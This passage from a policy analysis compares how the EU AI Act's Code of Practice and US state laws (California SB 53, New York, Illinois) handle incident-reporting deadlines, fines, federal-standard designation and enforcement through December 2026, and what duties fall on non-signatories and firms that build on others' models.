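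If the man had survived with serious injuries, the EU deadline would have been 15 days, or 29 March, the same date as California's. Freshfields found the two systems' timing broadly similar, but it was comparing SB 53 with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive its first report by 6 March, while California's Office of Emergency Services might not receive one until 29 March, 23 days later.

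The EU also requires more reporting than the US states do. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, then send a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The states require only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. They allow later corrections but do not require them. It would be safest to keep one incident log, start it at the first reasonable suspicion, and decide separately which regulators must receive a report.

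### When a federal standard counts

SB 53 offers developers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated standards then complies with California's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones, and breaks California law if it fails to meet them.

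In AGORA's copy of the law, the clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish its framework and model reports in California. The clause also covers only federal standards, so the office could not designate the Code, even though the Code is stricter about many incidents.

New York has a similar clause, but a developer that uses it must send the state copies of its federal reports when it files them. Illinois goes further. Under the engrossed text of SB 315 (the version that passed its first chamber, before the governor signed the act), a developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with the whole act. However, the federal standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

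The voluntary federal regime is unlikely to qualify for designation because its underlying order does not require developers to report incidents. A future statute could qualify. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the bill's preemption clause might make designation unnecessary.

### How large the fines could be

For a firm with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum EU fine is 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove 300 violations to reach the same total. In New York, the first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, so it would take 101 violations to pass $300 million:

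$1 million + (100 × $3 million) = $301 million.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the number a court would find is uncertain. If a developer released twelve models without the risk summaries its framework required, a prosecutor would presumably claim at least twelve violations. The maximum fine for twelve would be $12 million, or about 0.1% of the firm's turnover. That would hardly deter the firm, but a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophic risk might.

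The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters most for small companies, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of that amount, while California could not fine a developer that small under SB 53. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a minor failure, since EU fines must be proportionate.

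A market restriction could cost more than a fine. If the firm earned $2 billion a year in the EU from the model, each month off the market would cost it about $167 million in sales, so two months of lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. None of the state laws lets a regulator withdraw a model because it is dangerous. The voluntary federal regime has no penalties, but the federal government has used export law against Anthropic, so a developer could still face federal action.

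### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's grace period for general-purpose models ended on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

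A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office's enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission has opened separate tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. These tools could be important for a small office, because a company's own engineers are often the first to know that it has ignored its framework.

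The first formal requests for information went out in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mätzler's date of 24 August is more likely than Mondaq's date of 29 August. Besides the requests on safety and security, Mondaq describes others about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Receiving a request therefore did not necessarily mean that a company was suspected of having built a dangerous model.

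Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company asked about an AI system may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Providers of general-purpose models should not assume that they may also decline, because The Next Web reports that they can be fined for refusing an information request. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

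According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. That month, the AI Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents, the automation of AI research and its enforcement work. By early December, no fine under the rules for general-purpose models was publicly known.

Four months is a short time for a complex investigation, so the lack of fines does not show that the Commission is reluctant to act. But it is under pressure both to hold back and to enforce. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported. Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six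 months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

California has had less visible enforcement. Its attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, but no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by December. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether developers are complying. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information. If the first report lists no incidents, legislators will have to work out whether nothing serious happened or the definition was too narrow to cover what did.

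### Firms that did not sign the Code

Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, do not have to use its risk tiers or format, but the Act still requires them to evaluate their systemic-risk models, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft.

The Act requires a company that has not signed the Code to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code's reporting deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days do not bind it directly. If its model weights were stolen and it reported this on the seventh day, it might argue that it had needed the time to confirm the theft. The AI Office could reply that other companies report within five days. A developer that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom but is less certain what the regulator will accept.

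Staying outside the EU's Code of Practice does not change a firm's obligations in the United States. If Meta has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, California law requires it to publish a framework. Meta could base its case to the Commission that it complies with the AI Act on that framework, but it would have to add risks that California's law does not cover, such as manipulation.

### Firms that build on others' models

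Most companies that use frontier models have none of these duties. For example, a Dutch bank might build a customer assistant by fine-tuning an American model on a small amount of data. The bank has not trained a frontier model, so the state laws do not cover it. It also does not count as the model's provider in the EU unless its modification passes the Commission's threshold of one third of the original training compute.

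The bank still has duties for its own product. Since 2 August 2026, it has normally had to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system. If it also used the model to decide who gets a loan, the EU's rules for high-risk systems would apply from December 2027. Those rules cover ordinary discrimination against loan applicants, whether or not it counts as a systemic risk.

The AI Act also gives the bank some rights against the developer. A provider of a general-purpose model must give certain technical information to companies that build on the model. The bank can report suspected violations by the provider through a special channel at the Commission.

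The two companies need to cooperate on incidents, because the bank may be the first to notice a problem. Under the Code, the developer must tell customers how to report incidents to it. The bank would be wise to agree in its contract how quickly each side must warn the other. It should also plan for losing access to the model, since an EU restriction or an American export order could end that access with little notice. A second model from another supplier would help, but if both suppliers were American, one change in export policy could cut off both.
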